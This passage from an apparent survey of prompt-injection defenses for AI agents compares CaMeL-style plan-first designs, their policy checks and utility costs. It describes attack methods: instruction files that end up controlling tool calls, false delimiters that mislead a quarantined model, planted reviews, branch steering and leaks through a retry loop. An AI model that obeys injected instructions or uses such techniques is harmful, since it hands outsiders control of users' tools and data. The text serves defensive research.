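The labels and policies matter as much as the split between the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but task completion fell sharply. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planning model wrote a program that read instructions from the file and called the matching tool for each one, so whoever wrote the file controlled the tool calls, which the design was meant to prevent.

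An agent can also have an attack success rate of zero because it does almost nothing. *CapLite* (2026), which adapts the plan-first approach to small models, marks such cases in its results. With Granite-4.2-8B, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed fewer than 10 per cent of its tasks with or without an attack. The same was true of DRIFT on four small models. Results need to show task completion alongside attack success, because attack success alone makes an agent that completes few tasks look safe.

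The approach may not require a loss of useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that its own system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of utility, though nobody else appears to have repeated that result. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which enforces the rules through a programming language's type system, so that one agent can work step by step without a separate planner. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one. In the exception, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a planted review that recommended another, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

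Defenses for computer-use agents, which work through screenshots and mouse clicks, also increase token use. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL for such agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version of Microsoft's FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

### Wrong values in a fixed plan

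CaMeL limits what an outsider can make the system do, but its quarantined model still reads the untrusted text and can misread it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) exploits this with false delimiters, text that makes one field of a record appear to end and another begin. A conventional parser wouldn't treat these as boundaries, but the model does and extracts the wrong value. The attack succeeded in 49.1 per cent of cases with no defence, 25.0 per cent with CaMeL's separate models but no policies, and 23.1 per cent with its normal policies.

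The policies helped so little because CaMeL's published code had a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, the code didn't carry the label over, so the policy check treated the value as trustworthy. Better code can fix that, but the extracted value may still be wrong, and if the policy lets a customer's message determine the delivery date, a wrong date will pass. For important values like this date, the application can use a separate form field instead of asking a model.

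*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, discusses three other weaknesses. One is branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program notifies a manager about urgent messages and files the rest, whoever writes a message can choose either outcome but can't add a third. *The LLMbda Calculus* raised the other two. CaMeL's interpreter misses some cases in which untrusted data influences a result indirectly, and its loop for retrying failed programs can leak information, because each refusal reveals something about the data that caused it.

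These are real limits, but they are much narrower than the original problem. A developer can read the program and list everything an outsider could make it do, which isn't possible when a single model reads the message and can call all the tools.

### Whether the reading is a boundary

Vendors disagree about whether a model's unexpected reading of a string counts as a vulnerability. Google declined to treat hidden text in calendar titles or URL fragments as one, while Microsoft fixed the fragment problem in its browser assistant.

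A serious argument for Google's position is that a security commitment is useful only if the vendor can keep it, and no vendor can guarantee how a model will read a string. David C's analysis for the NCSC supports the second point. He writes that a conventional confused deputy can be fixed, but language models are "inherently confusable", so organisations can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He advises them to treat prompt injection as a continuing risk and to distrust any product that claims to stop it. A vendor that treated every successful wording as a vulnerability would never finish patching them.

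The opposing argument is that customers use a product rather than a bare model. The vendor chose to connect the model to a mailbox and promises to keep outsiders out of that mailbox. David C's account also supports this side, because he measures the possible damage of an injection by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Microsoft reports that indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material the model processes, is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

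The fourth condition reconciles much of this. If a report establishes only the first three conditions, a vendor can reasonably treat the problem as a weakness in a protective layer. If it also establishes the fourth, as Rehberger's full attack on Copilot did, the vendor has broken an ordinary promise about access to data, regardless of which component misread the string.

False answers are the hard case. An assistant that gives a wrong support number on a bank's website exposes nobody's data, but it lets an outsider speak through a channel that the user trusts. Whether this is something "the outsider may not do" depends on what the vendor has promised, and a practical test is whether a fixed rule could prevent it. A vendor can promise that its assistant will never receive invisible tag characters or the fragment of a URL, and an outside tester can check that, but no vendor can promise that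 its assistant will never repeat a false claim from a web page. Refusing to make the first promise is a product choice that the limits of language models don't excuse.

The same test applies to a developer deciding whether to build a system. David C wants the main protections to be deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He writes that the system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.
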